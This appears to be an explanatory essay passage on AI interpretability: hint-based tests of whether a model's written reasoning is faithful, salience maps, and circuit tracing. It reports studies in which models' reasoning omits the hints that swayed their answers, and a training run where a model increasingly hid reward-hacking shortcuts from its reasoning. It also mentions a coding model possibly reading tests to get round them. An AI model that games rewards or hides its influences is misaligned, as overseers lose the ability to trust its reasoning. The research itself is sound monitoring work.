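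Written reasoning can also omit influences from the prompt. Researchers test for this by adding a hint that points to a wrong answer in a multiple-choice question. *Lie to Me* (2026) uses six kinds of hint, adapted from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues. One is a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B, and another puts the supposed answer in the question's metadata. According to *Thought Branches* (2025), earlier experiments had found that such hints shift models' answers even when the reasoning never mentions them. The hint might cause a single bad step, or slightly bias many sentences so that none looks wrong. *Thought Branches* tells these apart by having the model rewrite its reasoning from different points and comparing the resulting answers.

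*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced an open-weight model.

| Reasoning | Final answer | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| mentions the hint | mentions the hint | 32.4% |
| mentions the hint | omits it | 55.4% |
| omits it | mentions the hint | 0.5% |
| omits it | omits it | 11.8% |

The reasoning mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases, compared with 33% for the final answer, so it was much more informative. But the researchers counted mentions by keyword, and reasoning can mention a hint without stating that the hint determined the answer. The 88% is therefore probably an upper limit on how often the reasoning included such a statement.

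Training can make omissions more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on the written reasoning itself. The model was learning to take shortcuts that earned reward without doing the task properly. During training, signs of these shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, while words about them in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, mentions stayed roughly constant.

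The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google as saying that it avoids training models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning. Another approach is to train models to disclose more. Siegel and Turpin report in *Beyond the Black Box* that standard models usually hid it when they followed a cue such as the professor's opinion, while models trained to admit this almost always did.

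Checking that the written reasoning is correct doesn't show that the model used it. *TRUE* (Yang, 2026) gives the written steps to a separate program, without the original question, and checks whether it can reach the right answer. The program succeeded 98% of the time on average for school arithmetic problems that GPT-4o-mini had answered correctly, but only 39% of the time for questions that require facts from several documents. This test shows only whether the steps are enough to reach the answer. Claude's account of carrying the 1 would presumably pass, because it describes a correct way to add 36 and 59. Yang also criticises removal methods because they identify influential parts of the input without showing how the reasoning fits together.

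For hints, though, removal is a better test than reading the model's reasoning. Researchers know that a hint mattered because the answers change when they add it. A developer can run the same comparison with any suspicious part of a prompt, even if the reasoning doesn't mention it. If a sample answer in the shop prompt gives nine as the Sunday opening time, the model might copy it and then justify "nine" by misreading the opening hours. The reasoning would lead the developer to check the hours, but removing the sample answer would show where "nine" came from.

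### What circuit tracing adds and costs

The addition result came from circuit tracing, which tries to follow the model's computation. *Circuit Tracing* describes how researchers train a replacement model to imitate parts of the original using features, internal units that often stand for a recognisable concept. The replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku used 30 million features. Researchers then draw a graph for one prompt, with active features as nodes and connections showing how they affect each other. CAGE's graph instead uses pieces of text as nodes, so it can show that one sentence influenced another but not what information passed between them.

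The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A salience map would presumably highlight "capital" and "Dallas" whether the model had worked out the state first or had associated Dallas directly with Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found both routes in the model's attribution graph. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that an intermediate step about the state affected the answer, even though "Texas" doesn't appear in the text.

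Circuit tracing can also show where in the text a model plans a word. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit", the last word of the second line, were already active at the line break before that line. The researchers found this kind of planning in about half of the poems they examined. An input map can't show it, because the map scores what each token contributed when it entered the model, and by the middle layers the position of a line break can hold information from elsewhere in the prompt.

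This takes far more work than making a salience map. Someone has to train a replacement model, then label its features and group them by hand, and the original model must be open-weight. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published examples as successes that show a small fraction of what the model does. The replacement model doesn't match the original exactly, so they treat each graph as hypotheses to test on the original.

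The method also can't show why the model attended to one token and not another, because it treats the original model's attention weights as fixed. In the shop example, it could therefore miss the role of "Sunday" in the question, as layer-wise relevance propagation does when it holds attention constant.

| Account | What it gives for 36 + 59 | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
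| Salience map | both numbers mattered | gradients or repeated runs | how the model combined them |
| Model's own explanation | add the columns and carry the 1 | one more question | the method the model used |
| Circuit tracing | an estimate and a last digit, found in parallel | weights, a trained replacement model and expert labelling | attention, and most of the other mechanisms |

### When the location is enough

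Much of this may not matter to a developer who only wants to fix a prompt, since a salience map points to places in the text that the developer can edit. If a sample answer contains the wrong Sunday time and removing it corrects the replies, the developer doesn't need to know how the model copied the time. The restaurant map helped locate a faulty example without showing how the model compared dishes with preferences. Even a complete account of the computation would help fix the prompt only if it identified a sentence the developer could change.

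This defence is sound but limited. Knowing which text the map highlights helps a developer work out which passage to read first, whether a retrieved document affected a claim, or which of two conflicting instructions had more influence on the reply. In each case, the developer can check the map by removing the text and running the prompt again, without needing a theory of how the model got from the prompt to the reply.

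Other questions do depend on the computation, such as whether an edit will work on inputs the developer hasn't tried. The model that copies the first time listed and the model that picks the earliest time have the same map, but moving the Sunday hours to the front fixes only the model that copies. That model would then give the Sunday time to customers who ask about weekdays.

A salience map also doesn't show whether the fault is in the prompt's text at all. In the mathematics failures, the maps highlighted the right numbers but didn't show why the model miscalculated. Maps can be similarly unhelpful when a model invents facts. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replied that it couldn't find a record of him. They traced this reply to "can't answer" features, which are active by default and are suppressed by familiar names. When the researchers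 artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model named a seemingly random sport. A map for that sport would probably highlight the name and the word "sport", neither of which is a mistake the developer could correct.

A salience map also can't show that a model reached the right answer for the right reason. A model that always copies the first time listed would answer weekday questions correctly, and the map would brightly highlight the correct time. The map doesn't show what the model was trying to do either, which limits its use in checking for deliberate shortcuts. If a map highlights the test file, a coding model may have read the tests to understand the task or to find a way round them.

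Developers can often settle such questions without looking inside the model. If they suspect that the shop assistant copies the first time in the prompt, they can change "nine" to "eleven". The answer "eleven" would support that suspicion, while "ten" would suggest that the assistant either picks the earliest time or now reads the Sunday hours correctly. To tell these two apart, developers can ask about a weekday with the same edited prompt. The assistant would answer "eleven" if it reads the hours correctly and "ten" if it picks the earliest time.
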